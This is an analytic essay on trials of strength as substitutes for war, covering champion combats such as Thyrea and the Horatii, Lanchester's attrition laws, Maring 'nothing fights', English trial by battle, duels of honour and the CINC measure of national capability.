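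In the 36 fights between *Philotrypesis* sp. B males that Moore's team observed, the rivals were less evenly matched than males paired at random, which suggests that males picked out weaker opponents and attacked them. Using assessment this way defeats the purpose of a trial of strength. Only six of the fights were over a particular female, and the researchers think that the males were removing future competitors, a strategy that nobody had documented in nature before. Four of the 36 losers suffered life-threatening injuries, fewer than in *Sycoscapter*, but weaker males were more likely to be attacked.

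## Champion combat between armies

Animals have to test their own strength, but in champion combat each army chooses one or a few warriors to settle a dispute by fighting in place of the rest. This is the closest thing in the history of warfare to a binding trial of strength. The most famous cases are known from accounts written decades or centuries later, so the reliability of the source matters as much as the result.

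### The Battle of the Champions

In about 546 BC the Greek city-states of Sparta and Argos were fighting over Thyrea, a border district that Sparta had cut off and occupied. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), the Argive army marched out to save the land, and the two sides agreed that 300 men from each should fight and that the winners would own Thyrea. The rest of both armies went home, because soldiers who stayed to watch might have joined in if they saw their own men losing.

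By nightfall, three of the 600 picked men were still alive: the Argives Alcenor and Chromios, and the Spartan Othryades. The two Argives thought they had won and ran to Argos. Othryades stripped the Argive dead, took their arms to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies returned the next day, the Argives claimed victory because more of their men had survived, and the Spartans claimed it because their man had stayed on the field while the Argives left. The quarrel turned into a full battle, which Sparta won, with many dead on both sides.

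The agreement covered both armies, but Herodotus mentions no oath, no umpire and no rule for deciding who had won if both sides had survivors. Sending the armies away stopped them from interfering, but left nobody except the champions to see how the fight ended. In a later version, from a collection attributed to Plutarch, a council of Greek states inspects the field and awards the land to Sparta. In Herodotus's version the fight was too close to settle the dispute, and neither side knowingly broke the agreement, since each believed it had won.

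The trial did not save many lives either. Peter Krentz estimated in *Casualties in Hoplite Battles* (1985) that the winners of a battle between Greek heavy infantry lost about 5 per cent of their men and the losers about 14 per cent. At those rates, a battle between two armies of 3,000 would have killed about 570 men, and the trial killed 597. Arieti adds in a commentary on Herodotus that the men who died in the trial were the best each city had.

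Herodotus wrote about a century after the event, and parts of the story are suspiciously neat. Armies rarely fight until 99.5 per cent of the men are dead. Even if the two sides were perfectly matched and nobody ran, the fight would come down to exactly two men against one only about one time in 15. Dillery (1996) argues in *Reconfiguring the Past* that Herodotus unintentionally tended to present duels with a sole survivor as tests that a second contest had to ratify, and that he told Thermopylae on the same pattern. If so, the sequence of an indecisive trial followed by a decisive battle may owe something to the way he told stories. According to Ancient World Magazine's *The Battle of the Champions*, scholars who believe that Greek armies fought by agreed rules often cite Thyrea as evidence. It is weak evidence, because the only detailed account ends with the agreement collapsing.

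The land dispute itself was real and lasted for generations. Thucydides, in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), reports that in 420 BC Argive envoys in Sparta asked for a state or a private person to arbitrate it. Sparta refused, but eventually accepted a fifty-year truce during which either city could challenge the other to settle the ownership of the land by battle, "as on a former occasion, when both sides claimed the victory". Neither could issue a challenge during plague or war in either city, and neither army could pursue the other across the frontier.

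These terms would have stopped a city from choosing a moment when its rival was weak, and would have limited the killing somewhat. Thucydides does not say how many men would have fought. His remark about the earlier battle gives Herodotus some support, though he does not mention the 300. The Spartans at first thought the idea "mere folly". They already held the land, so they could only lose by accepting a challenge, but they agreed because they badly wanted Argos as a friend. The terms were to take effect only after the Argive people approved them and the envoys swore oaths. Argos allied with Athens that summer instead, and the rematch never took place.

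### The Horatii and Curiatii

The Roman historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), tells how Rome and its neighbour Alba Longa chose champions in the seventh century BC. The Alban commander proposed the idea. He warned the Roman king, Tullus, that the Etruscans were watching and could attack both armies once a battle had exhausted them. Tullus was eager to fight and sure he would win, but he did not object. Each army happened to include a set of triplets, well matched in age and strength. The three Horatii fought for Rome and the three Curiatii for Alba, and the losing nation was to submit peacefully to the other.

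A treaty bound both peoples, and the threat of divine punishment was meant to make the loser keep it. A Roman priest called on Jupiter to strike the Romans if they broke it first, then killed a pig with a flint to show how Jupiter should strike them. The Albans swore an oath of their own.

Two of the Romans died early in the fight, while all three Albans were wounded. The last Horatius, who was unhurt, ran away, and his opponents followed as fast as their wounds allowed. He then turned and killed them one at a time.

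Alba complied at first. When its commander asked for orders under the treaty, Tullus told him to keep his men ready for war with the Etruscan city of Veii. Livy writes that the Albans came to resent having let three soldiers decide the fate of their state. Their commander secretly encouraged Rome's enemies to go to war, then held his troops back from the battle. Tullus had him executed, destroyed Alba and moved its people to Rome. The Albans had lost only three men in the trial, so they still had an army with which to resist.

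Livy wrote some six hundred years later about a period that historians treat as largely legendary. He admits that his sources disagreed about which triplets belonged to which city, and that he followed the majority partly out of sympathy. The story is poor evidence about early Rome, but it shows that Romans of Livy's day could easily imagine a defeated people accepting the result of a trial and later going back on it.

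### Gibeon and Goliath

The second book of Samuel in the Hebrew Bible describes a trial that ended in a draw. After the death of King Saul, his son Ish-bosheth and David each ruled part of the Israelites. Their commanders, Abner and Joab, met with their troops at the pool of Gibeon. Abner proposed that the young men should "arise and play" before them, and Joab agreed. Twelve men from each side came forward. Each seized his opponent by the head and drove a sword into his side, and all of them fell together. A fierce battle followed that day, in which Abner lost 360 men and Joab 20. Joab called off the pursuit at dusk, but the war went on for a long time.

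The text mentions no stake or promise, so it is unclear whether anyone expected the twelve to decide the war. Some commentators think a sporting match turned deadly. Omanson and Ellington, in a handbook for Bible translators quoted on translation.bible, think it much more likely that the best men of each side fought to the death by agreement.

If the biblical numbers are right, the trial between twelve pairs of fighters did not show how one-sided the battle would be. The unequal losses do not prove an equally large gap in fighting skill, since soldiers are easiest to kill once they run, but the trial also could not show which army would run first.

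Bible Gateway's *ESV Reformation Study Bible* compares the fight at Gibeon with the better-known one between David and Goliath, and notes that neither prevented large-scale bloodshed. Goliath, the Philistine champion, had proposed that the people whose man lost would serve the other side. But when David killed him, the Philistines fled instead of submitting, and the Israelites chased them and cut them down.

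### Bordeaux, 1283

The most elaborate medieval agreement to hold a champion combat never led to a fight. In 1282 the Sicilians rebelled against their French king, Charles of Anjou, and Peter of Aragon took the island. That winter the two kings agreed to meet at Bordeaux on 1 June 1283, each with a hundred knights. According to *Sliced and diced* (Pilling, 2019), the prize was the crown of Sicily. But the Catalan chronicler Muntaner, who wrote about forty years later, describes a quarrel over honour, in which Charles accused Peter of entering his territory without first declaring war. Peter called this a lie and offered to fight him alone, or with ten, fifty or a hundred men a side. He also offered Charles the advantage in weapons because Charles was older.

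Both kings swore on the Gospels and gave pledges, and each accepted the penalty for treason if he failed to appear. Bordeaux belonged to Edward I of England, whom they chose as judge. Peter added a clause that neither king could bring more than the hundred knights who were to fight.

According to Muntaner, Charles wanted the combat because he had lost control of the sea and expected much of southern Italy to revolt. Would-be rebels who knew that a combat was coming would wait for the result, for fear of what Charles would do to them if Peter lost. Muntaner calls this the only time that anyone tricked Peter in a war, because Peter was about to take Charles's lands without a fight. Muntaner favoured the Aragonese and could not have known what Charles was thinking, so the motive is partly his guess. But Charles did ask for a truce until the combat. Peter refused and spent part of the interval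 capturing towns on the Italian mainland.

The two kings' oaths did not bind their allies. Pope Martin IV condemned the duel, forbade Edward to preside over it and declared Peter deposed. Philip III of France, Charles's nephew, supplied sixty of Charles's hundred knights and went to Bordeaux with thousands more. *Battle of Malta (8 June 1283)* (2019) puts this second force at 8,000 or 12,000, depending on the chronicler. It describes a planned ambush, on the pretext that Philip had not agreed to the duel's terms.

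*The hooded knight* (Pilling, 2019) retells the Catalan tradition's account of the day. Peter arrived at dawn in disguise and asked Edward's seneschal, the official who governed the region, whether he could guarantee the king of Aragon's safety. The seneschal said he could not and that he considered Peter released from his oath. Peter then threw back his hood, rode around the combat enclosure while Charles's knights were still asleep, and escaped across the Pyrenees. Each king could now accuse the other of failing to appear. A week later Peter's fleet defeated Charles's off Malta, and the war over Sicily continued until 1302.

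The chapter on Malta calls the Bordeaux affair a "chivalric charade" and says neither side meant it to settle anything. Nobody lost, so no loser ever had to honor the agreement by giving up Sicily. Charles may still have gained several months from the promise of a trial alone.

### How often champions settled a dispute

In *Trials by combat, tournaments, and duels* (2013), the military historian Van Creveld writes that people often meant champion combat to replace or end a war, but that in most cases the parties violated the agreement and hostilities began or resumed. He also finds that writers have never clearly distinguished champion combat between armies, which have no common judge, from judicial combat, in which a judge commands both sides.

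The Greek historian Polybius claimed in the second century BC that many Romans had volunteered for single combat to decide a whole battle. A WEHOonline newspaper column, *Has an Important Battle Ever Been Decided by Single Combat?*, cites plenty of stories but few documented cases. Romans certainly fought duels in wartime, until at least 45 BC, but most seem to have fought for glory. Livy, for example, tells how a Latin horseman challenged the Roman consul's son before a battle in 340 BC, to show how far a Latin horseman surpassed a Roman. The son won, but the consul condemned him to death for disobeying an order not to leave his post to fight.

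Each man fought that duel to show off his side's cavalry, and neither had the authority to stake anything on the result. Polish knights fought similar duels, called *harce*, before battles and during sieges from the thirteenth to the sixteenth century. *‘Harce’, or Single Combat before the Battle* describes them mainly as a prelude to battle, but adds that a duel between commanders or chosen warriors sometimes decided the outcome without one.

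The Primary Chronicle of medieval Rus records one case in which single combat apparently settled a conflict. In 1022 Prince Mstislav fought Rededia, prince of the Kasogs, a people of the north Caucasus, and killed him. He took Rededia's family and imposed tribute on the Kasogs, who do not seem to have resisted. But besides providing information about who would win a battle, the duel killed the Kasogs' leader, which made their army weaker as well as less hopeful. When a king is his own champion, the losing side may comply because nobody is left to organise further resistance.

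The winning side can also break the agreement. In a story from sixteenth-century Ethiopia, the Muslim commander Mahfuz challenged any Christian to a duel, on condition that both armies would withdraw afterwards. A Christian named Gabriel Andreas killed him and carried his head back to the ranks, and the Christian army charged instead of withdrawing.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases, because storytellers had reason to remember dramatic duels, and a quiet withdrawal after a minor duel may have left no record. But the surviving accounts include no well-documented case of an army that could have won a battle giving up a valuable prize because its champion had lost.

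### Lanchester's two laws

Even if both sides had kept their promises, a duel would have been a good substitute for a battle only if the army with the better champion would usually have won the battle. *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, offers a way to think about this by describing how two forces wear each other down.

Suppose that side A has 100 fighters and side B has 300, but that each of A's fighters is four times as effective as each of B's. In hand-to-hand fighting on a narrow front, each man can face only one opponent at a time, and the extra men on the larger side have to wait their turn. A then loses one man for every four that it kills. Killing all 300 of B's men costs it 300/4 = 75 men, so A wins with 25 left. Lanchester's linear law expresses this in general. If a and b are the effectiveness of one fighter on each side, and A and B are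 the numbers still fighting, the quantity

aA − bB

stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger product wins. Here A starts with 4 × 100 = 400 and B with 1 × 300 = 300.

With long-range weapons, every man can shoot at any opponent, so numbers count twice. A larger force fires more shots, and it also spreads the enemy's shots over more men. Each side's losses per minute are proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

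dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating this shows that the quantity

aA² − bB²

stays constant. This is the square law. A now starts with 4 × 100² = 40,000 and B with 300² = 90,000. When A has nobody left, B² must equal 90,000 − 40,000 = 50,000, so B wins with about 224 men.

Suppose A has 100 men and B has 300. Each of A's men kills an opponent every 25 minutes on average, and each of B's men kills one every 100 minutes. In the first minute A loses about three men and B loses about four. That is 3 per cent of A's force but only 1.3 per cent of B's, and the gap between these rates keeps growing.

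| Minutes | A's men | B's men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 72 | 266 |
| 20 | 46 | 242 |
| 30 | 23 | 228 |
| 40 | about 0 | 224 |

The last surviving Horatius ran from his three opponents because they would have had the advantage of numbers if they attacked together. Once they were far enough apart, he fought them one at a time.

### What a duel reveals about a battle

A's champion is the favourite under either law. If his advantage works in the duel as it does in the battle, he has a four in five chance of killing B's champion before being killed. So the duel usually points to the right winner under the linear law and the wrong one under the square law.

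A duel cannot resolve a disagreement about what kind of battle the armies will fight. A and B may agree on how many men each has and that A's are four times as effective. Both can still expect to win if A expects a crowded hand-to-hand fight and B expects an exchange of arrows on open ground. They also agree about who is likely to win the duel, so its result gives neither a reason to change its mind.

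A duel could be more useful if the rivals could count each other's men but were unsure how good they were. To beat 300 men with 100, A needs fighters more than three times as effective as B's under the linear law and more than nine times as effective under the square law. Suppose B thinks A's men are either twice as effective as its own, so that B would win under both laws, or ten times as effective, so that A would. A's champion would win two thirds of the time in the first case and ten elevenths of the time in the second. His victory would therefore raise the odds that A has the stronger army by a factor of only 1.36. B would learn more from his defeat, which would divide those odds by almost 3.7.

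A duel between champions tests only the best fighter in each army, while a battle depends much more on how the ordinary soldiers fight. If one army had 100 men and the other 300, and skill were spread in the same way through both, the best fighter would be in the larger army three times out of four, so even a duel would partly reflect numbers. But a threefold advantage in numbers would be far more decisive in a battle between men of equal skill. A fight between equal teams, like the one at Thyrea, tests more men than a duel but removes any advantage in numbers.

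However, a duel can help cause the result it seems to predict. The Philistines ran when they saw Goliath dead, and most battles end when one side loses the will to fight, long before either is wiped out. An army that treats its champion's death as a sign from heaven may lose a battle that Lanchester's equations predict it would win.

### Which law fits real battles

Lanchester thought the linear law described ancient combat and the square law described modern combat with aimed fire. Researchers have found it hard to confirm either law, because they need to know both sides' strength day by day.

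J. H. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, found that the square law closely reproduced American troop strength during the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. He had no daily figures for the Japanese garrison and calculated them from the equations, so he tested the law against only one side's record. Jerome Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, had daily data for both sides in the German offensive of December 1944 and found that the linear law fitted better. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, reported that several versions of the equations fitted about equally well and that none of the basic laws fitted the data.

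In a more controlled test, described in *An Empirical Test of Lanchester's Square Law* (2005), Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams staged battles between groups of fire ants in different ratios and counted the dead. A group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its numbers, not to their square. The ants fight at close quarters, as Lanchester's linear law assumes.

The evidence supports the square law less than its fame suggests, and the linear law is at best a rough guide to close combat. No ancient battle has records good enough to test either law. Champion combat flourished when armies fought with hand weapons. Individual skill probably counted for more against numbers then than it did later, so a duel may have predicted the outcome of a battle better than it would now.

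### Who proposes champions and who refuses

A side should agree to a binding duel if the lives it would save are worth more to it than the chance of victory it would give up. In the example, which side is eager for the duel depends on the law that governs the battle. The last row of the table leaves out the champions' lives.

| | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a battle | A wins and loses 75 men | B wins and loses 76 men |
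| A's chance of winning a duel | 80% | 80% |
| Side that gains by proposing a duel | B | A |
| The other side accepts if the prize is worth less to it than | 375 of A's men | about 95 of B's men |

Under the linear law, B would almost certainly lose the battle, so a one-in-five chance of winning a duel is better. A gives up 20 per cent of the prize on average and saves 75 men, so it should accept the duel unless the prize is worth more than 75/0.2 = 375 lives. Under the square law, A would lose the battle and needs the duel, while B would give up 80 per cent of the prize on average to save 76 men. B would fight the battle only if the prize were worth more than 76 lives, and it prefers the battle to the duel once the prize is worth more than 76/0.8 = 95. B should therefore refuse the duel in most disputes it is willing to fight over.

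A small army of excellent fighters therefore has reason to propose a duel between champions, which a large army of ordinary fighters has reason to refuse. A side with one exceptional man has an even stronger reason to propose one, as Goliath's forty days of unanswered challenges suggest. His opponents can infer from the challenge that accepting is probably a bad idea. Refusing an accurate test of an army's whole strength might reveal that it is weak, but refusing a duel does not, because the army likely to win the battle has the best reason to refuse.

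Some sides also had motives beyond the fight itself. Alba wanted to keep both armies strong enough to face the Etruscans. Rome could share this motive, which may be the best basis for an honest agreement. Charles of Anjou, if Muntaner is right, wanted to gain time. Argos wanted a chance to win back land it could not recover any other way, while Sparta, which held the land, had nothing to gain from a contest except Argos's goodwill.

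## Ritual battles, trial by battle and duels of honour

Stories about champions mostly describe single events written down long afterwards, but other limited fights happened so often that they followed settled rules. The Maring of New Guinea began their wars with an arranged battle at bowshot range, English courts let hired fighters decide who owned a piece of land, and European gentlemen duelled over insults. Only the Maring battles brought together the forces that would fight a larger war, so they come closest to a trial of strength. The result of an English trial by battle depended largely on money, and a duel showed mainly that both men were willing to risk their lives.

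### The "nothing fights" of the Maring

The Maring live in two mountain valleys in Papua New Guinea. The anthropologist Roy Rappaport lived with one of their groups, the Tsembaga, in 1962 and 1963. In *Pigs for the Ancestors* (1984, first published in 1968), he reconstructs Maring warfare from the memories of men who had fought before Australian officials arrived in the 1950s. He warns that it is "difficult or impossible to know what actually occurred" from such war stories.

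A Maring group with a grievance called out to its enemies to meet at an agreed ground in a day or two. Both sides used the time to gather allies and clear the undergrowth. If a working party found its opponents already clearing the ground, it withdrew until they had finished. On the day, the two sides formed lines within easy bowshot of each other, behind shields about five feet tall and half as wide. Men darted out to shoot, or stood in the open to show their courage. Their arrows had no feathers and seldom killed. The Maring called this a "nothing fight" or "small fight", to distinguish it from the "true fight" with axes that often followed.

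| | Nothing fight | Axe fight | Rout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bows, perhaps throwing spears | Axes and jabbing spears as well | The same, in a charge |
| Length | Four or five days in some cases | Weeks, perhaps months, with breaks | A day |
| Deaths | Usually few, but two or three in one fight | Few on most days; four on each side in one war | 18 Tsembaga in one day, six of them women and children |
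| How it ended | Settlement, flight or escalation | Truce, often for ten years or more | Survivors fled and the victors wrecked their gardens and houses |

During a nothing fight, each side could count the other's men and see which allies had come. Rappaport suggests that, with this information, evenly matched sides might settle and a clearly weaker side might flee before the fighting with axes began. In the animal models, by contrast, evenly matched rivals are the most likely to go on to dangerous fighting. But human groups can bargain, and seeing equal lines might make both sides less confident of winning. Rappaport admits he has little evidence for this. Some informants told him that a weaker group had fled in this way during a second round of fighting between the Merkai, a Tsembaga clan, and their neighbours the Dimbagai-Yimyagai, but others disagreed.

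He has better evidence that a nothing fight could end a quarrel by making the deaths on each side equal. The Maring believed a group should kill one enemy for each of its own people the enemy had killed. The two lines stood close enough to shout to each other, and in several cases they agreed to stop after a death on one side matched an earlier one on the other. These fights satisfied a demand for revenge, and the talks that followed did not depend on which side was stronger.

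For the same reason, a nothing fight could also make the war it was meant to prevent more likely. When the Tuguma, the Tsembaga's eastern neighbours, fought a group called the Tsevent, some of the Tsembaga allies on each side lamented aloud that brothers should not fight. But arrows had killed two or three Tuguma, and Rappaport thinks the pleas might have had more effect if no more than one man had died.

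### Escalation and the reliability of allies

As the days passed, some men shouted that they had had enough of the nothing fight and wanted a serious one, while others argued for peace. If those who wanted peace prevailed, groups that had been friends could resume their friendship. Rappaport thinks the men who wanted a serious fight often, perhaps usually, prevailed. Each side then withdrew for at least two days of ritual and hung up its sacred "fighting stones", which put it in debt to its ancestors and allies for their help and made the opponents formal enemies. Members of the two groups could no longer speak to each other or eat each other's food. They could still make a truce, but they could not reconcile until the group had gone through a ritual cycle that often took a decade or more. The penalties for escalating gave both sides a reason to settle while they were still using only bows.

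The axe fight was mostly static. Men in the front rank duelled from behind their shields, supported by archers, and took turns with those behind them. Each side waited to charge until a day when the other's allies failed to come. In 1953 the Tuguma did not turn up to help the Tsembaga against the Kundagai, and the Kundagai killed 18 people that day. Rappaport estimates that the Tsembaga had numbered 250 to 300 a generation earlier, so the rout may have killed about one in fifteen of them. Another group, the Kanump-Kaur, fled with their families and pigs without fighting when they heard that their main allies would not come. Vayda collected similar accounts elsewhere among the Maring.

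A nothing fight was therefore a good test of how many allies had come, but the war depended on how long they would keep coming. Suppose A's allies turn up on 95 per cent of days and B's on 90 per cent, and a side loses the war on the first day when its allies are missing and the other side's are not. B's allies alone are missing on 9.5 per cent of days and A's alone on 4.5 per cent, so A wins about two wars in three. But in more than half of four-day nothing fights, both sides' allies turn up every day, and B sees no sign that it is the weaker side. In practice allies also grew tired of a quarrel that was not theirs, which a short fight would not have revealed.

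Nobody enforced the result of a nothing fight, and where the Maring did hold back, kinship seems to have mattered more than any estimate of strength. Clans within a local group intermarried so often that almost every neutral man had relatives on both sides of a quarrel. Because enemies could not share food, two brothers whose wives came from opposing clans would have had to choose between eating with each other and eating with their wives. When two Tsembaga clans once faced each other with shields raised, members of the other clans stood between them and persuaded them to stop. Separate local groups intermarried less and more often went on to fight. The war between the Merkai and the Dimbagai-Yimyagai began when a man shot another in the buttock for drinking the juice of his sugar cane. Neutrals stood on a knoll and threw rocks at both sides, but the fight still escalated. Rappaport suspects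 that a shortage of land lay behind it.

### Keeley's objection

In *War before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley disputed the idea that warfare in stateless societies was mostly ritual and fairly safe. He argued that its proponents had concentrated on stylised battles with few casualties and neglected raids, which were much more frequent and killed the most people, and massacres, which were rarer. Gat (2015) reports that other wide-ranging surveys of the evidence reached very similar conclusions.

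A second objection is that a battle may kill few people for reasons other than restraint. The Dugum Dani of western New Guinea became a famous example of harmless ritual warfare after the film *Dead Birds* showed their battles. Roscoe (2013), in a paper also titled *Dead Birds*, argues that the Dani were trying to kill each other and that the waterlogged valley floor got in their way. Large forces could meet only by arrangement, on two narrow strips of raised land, and pursuing a beaten enemy through the surrounding swamp was dangerous. If he is right, the small number of deaths is not evidence that the Dani had agreed to limit their fighting.

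The Maring fit Keeley's account only in part. Informants told Rappaport that night raids were rare, and most of the deaths he could count came from open fighting and from routs. Rappaport described the routs in the same chapter as the nothing fights, so he did not treat the nothing fight as typical of Maring war. A defender of the ritual reading can also reply that, despite heavy losses at later stages, the nothing fights could have saved lives overall by settling even a small share of quarrels. Rappaport's evidence is too limited to show whether they did.

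Keeley's point limits what a battle can predict. An arranged battle shows which side is stronger when both are prepared, but a raid succeeds by catching people unprepared. Where raids did most of the killing, a group that matched its enemy in arranged battles could still lose the war.

### How an English court tried a case by battle

The Normans brought trial by battle to England after 1066, and until 1179 it was the main procedure for deciding who owned a piece of land. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson 2011) describes how it worked. The claimant, called the demandant, got a royal writ ordering the occupier, called the tenant, to defend his right in court. Both sides needed a plausible case and a witness. If the judges still could not tell who was in the right, each side offered to prove its claim by having a champion fight for it. A champion showed he was ready to fight by handing the judge a glove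 with a penny in each finger.

On the appointed day the champions swore that their side's cause was just and that they were not using charms or sorcery. They fought with short clubs and small shields. According to British History Online, the clubs had a double-pointed head tipped with horn, and a legal writer of about 1290 says the men fought without armour, with bare heads, hands and feet. A champion lost if he died or cried "craven". The demandant's champion also lost if he had not won by the time the stars appeared, so a draw left the land with the tenant.

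The winner's side got the land, and the court ordered the sheriff to hand it over. The losing champion paid a fine of £3 for perjury and could never testify in court again. In theory he had sworn to something that he or his father had seen, and his defeat proved the oath false, but in practice the parties hired professionals. Henry of Fernberg agreed to fight for the Abbot of Glastonbury for £20, to be paid in stages. John of Smerill would get £8 if he won and nothing if he failed to land a blow. Some parties hired several champions to keep them from the other side. The Abbot of Meaux hired seven in a dispute over fishing rights, although only one would fight.

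### Leeson's auction

The economist Peter Leeson argues that trial by battle between hired champions tended to give disputed land to the side that valued it more. A landholder in Norman England usually needed the consent of his heirs, who stood to lose their inheritance, and of his lord, who might get a tenant unable to provide the services attached to the land. If a court gave land to someone who could make little use of it, it would probably stay with him. Judges who did not know the true owner therefore had reason to give the land to whichever side valued it more. They could not just ask, because both sides would exaggerate. But a good champion was expensive, so the side that valued the land more would spend more on one and would usually win.

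Leeson models the trial as an auction in which both bidders pay, and in which a higher bid improves a bidder's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If the demandant spends d and the tenant spends t, the demandant wins with probability

d/(d + t)

Each side increases its spending until another pound would add only a pound to what it expects to win. Each side's spending is then proportional to the value it puts on the land. If these values are v and w, the first side wins with probability v/(v + w), and together they spend vw/(v + w).

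Suppose that the land is worth £100 to one side and £60 to the other. They spend about £23 and £14 on champions, and the first side wins 62.5 per cent of the time. In an ordinary auction the first side would always win, at a price of just over £60. Leeson prefers the battle because somebody receives the money from an auction. If judges or losers could collect £60 from every disputed estate, they would have a strong incentive to encourage false claims. Champions had the same incentive, but they shared only about £37. Leeson counts all this spending as a social cost. For the battle, he adds the expected loss from the land going to the side that values it less, which is 0.375 × £40 = £15. The total is £52.50 for the battle and £60 for the auction. By his reckoning, the battle is better whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

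### Settling before the fight

If Leeson is right, most disputes should have ended before anyone fought. Once each side knew whom the other had hired, both could estimate who would win and settle on terms that reflected the odds. The historian M. J. Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally committed to a battle in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, or about one in five. Russell thought fuller records would raise the share fought to between a quarter and a third.

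These figures have weaknesses that Leeson acknowledges. Only 38 of the battles fought were in civil cases, and the total of 598 does not separate civil from criminal cases, so the share of land disputes that ended in a fight is unknown. Some battles did not happen because a party died or failed to appear. Leeson also uses cases from 1200 to 1250, when a tenant could ask for a jury instead, to support a theory about the years before 1179.

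Settlements let the parties share a prize that a battle would have given to one of them. In the twelfth century, Godfrey and Juliana of Shobnall settled after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana received one acre and 20 shillings at once. Godfrey kept the rest of the land for life, after which it was to pass to Juliana.

A trial can also mislead the side that is ahead. In one case, two champions fought to exhaustion over land that a knight named Edward held and a prior claimed. Both men sat down, neither dared attack again, and their employers agreed that Edward should keep the land for a yearly payment of 19 shillings. The prior and his men would have demanded more if they had known that Edward's champion had gone blind during the fight.

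Crowds came to watch, so when the parties settled at the last moment, the judges had the champions strike a few blows for show. Deaths were rare, and Russell found only one champion who died in a land case.

### Objections to the auction reading

How much people can spend depends on their wealth as well as on how much they value the land. Suppose the land is worth £100 to a claimant who can raise only £10, and £60 to a rich opponent. In Leeson's model the opponent's best reply is to spend about £14.50, which gives him a 59 per cent chance of winning, though he values the land less.

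Something like this may have happened in a Kentish case that Voth and Cassidy traced through the royal records in *Rose of Dover, Richard of Chilham and the duel for a manor*. Richard, an illegitimate son of King John, and his wife Rose began their claim to land at Lesnes in 1219. By the time of the battle in 1227, Richard was a habitual debtor, and Voth and Cassidy suggest that the other side may have chosen battle hoping the couple could not afford it. The couple won with the help of a £40 loan from Henry III, Richard's half-brother. In 1240 they leased the manor out for 16 years for 1,000 marks, about £667. A claimant could therefore have trouble raising even a small fraction of what the land was worth.

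Leeson anticipates the problem and argues that claimants could borrow, that a lord had reason to help a productive tenant pay for a champion, and that the courts seem to have barred battle between people of very different status. Richard did borrow, but from a royal half-brother, and few claimants had such a relative.

A high rate of settlement is also weak support for the theory. Any expensive and uncertain lawsuit gives both sides a reason to settle, whether or not it works like an auction. Leeson's other main evidence is that battle declined after 1179, in the same decades that landholders gained the freedom to sell without consent. He argues that courts no longer needed battle once land could be sold. But in 1179 Henry II also allowed tenants to choose a jury of twelve knights instead, and most did. Voth and Cassidy note that *Glanvill*, a legal treatise of the period, describes the word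 of twelve men as far preferable to the skill of one. Battle may have declined because tenants preferred juries.

Whichever reading is right, a champion's victory was little evidence of who would have won a private war over the land. Champions sold their skill on an open market and sometimes changed sides for more money, so their strength did not reflect that of the people they fought for. Money might also have bought soldiers, but a landholder's force in a war would have included his tenants, kin and lord, none of whom took part in the trial.

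Unlike agreements between armies, this binding trial had a court with authority over both sides. The king's officers delivered the land, and the losing side gave up its claim for good, whether or not it believed it would have lost a larger fight.

### Duels of honour

A duel of honour was a private combat over an insult, fought without a court's authority and usually against the law. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, study duels among European aristocrats from about 1500 to 1900. Men duelled over trivial incidents, under strict codes and in front of seconds, the friends who accompanied each man. Only people of a certain class could take part. Allen and Reed explain these features by the patronage system through which governments then filled high office. A patron had to trust a man whose conduct he could not easily check. A man who had spent years building connections had a lot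 to lose by cheating, but other people could not see how much he had invested in them.

On their account, duelling separated the men who had made this investment from those who had not. Suppose that refusing a challenge means exclusion from good society, a loss equivalent to 50 for a well-connected man and 5 for a marginal one. If each values his life at 200 and a duel carries a 5 per cent chance of death, the expected loss from fighting is 200 × 0.05 = 10. The well-connected man therefore fights and the marginal man refuses, so others can tell from a man's response to a challenge whether he has made the investment.

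The test works only within a range of danger. In this example, everyone refuses if the chance of death is above 25 per cent, and everyone fights if it is below 2.5 per cent. Within that range, a safer duel sorts men just as well and kills fewer of them. Kiesling, in *The Economics Of Duels*, notes that economists had usually seen the duel as a signal, which a man chooses to send about himself. Allen and Reed treat it as a screen, a test that others impose, so they have to explain who was allowed to take it.

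Rules about weapons and distance could adjust the danger of a duel. If pistol shots scatter over an area much wider than a man's body, doubling the distance spreads them over four times the area, so a shot that hits 20 per cent of the time at ten paces would hit about 5 per cent of the time at twenty. If half of all hits were fatal, one exchange of shots would kill each man with a probability of about 10 per cent at ten paces and 2.5 per cent at twenty, which is the bottom of the range in the example. Allen and Reed report that duels became less deadly over time. This is consistent with their theory, but it does not show that the codes were responsible, because changes in weapons and medical care could also have reduced deaths.

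Unlike a trial of strength, a duel gave information mostly through each man's decision to turn up, not through who won. Both men passed the test by standing their ground, even if one was then shot, so the result could not rank them. Willingness to bear losses matters in war too, but a duel tested whether a man feared disgrace among people he knew more than death. Observers could learn little from that about how long he or his government would keep fighting for a province, and nothing about how many soldiers they had.

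A duel over an insult also transferred no land or other prize, so the survivors had little to comply with. Reputation enforced the duty to accept a challenge, which may help explain why so many duels began over trifles.

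## Statistics of wars and laboratory bargaining experiments

A trial of strength is worth holding only if rivals learn something from it that they could not work out from visible facts, such as the size of each army or economy. Researchers can check this using modern wars, because governments have published budgets and census figures for two centuries and historians have recorded who won. Political scientists have used these records to study how well visible strength predicts victory, and whether governments learn enough from battles to make peace. Economists have studied similar choices in laboratories, where they can set each player's chance of winning.

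### Forecasting from visible strength

Most researchers measure a state's power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC, from the Correlates of War project, which compiles data on wars since 1816. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, lists its six parts. A state's score is its share of the world total in each part, averaged across the six, and the capability ratio is one side's score divided by the sum of both sides' scores.

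| Share of world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 2% | 6% |
| Military personnel | 8% | 3% |
| Iron and steel production | 1% | 5% |
| Energy consumption | 2% | 6% |
| Population | 16% | 2% |
| Urban population | 7% | 2% |
| Average (CINC score) | 6% | 4% |

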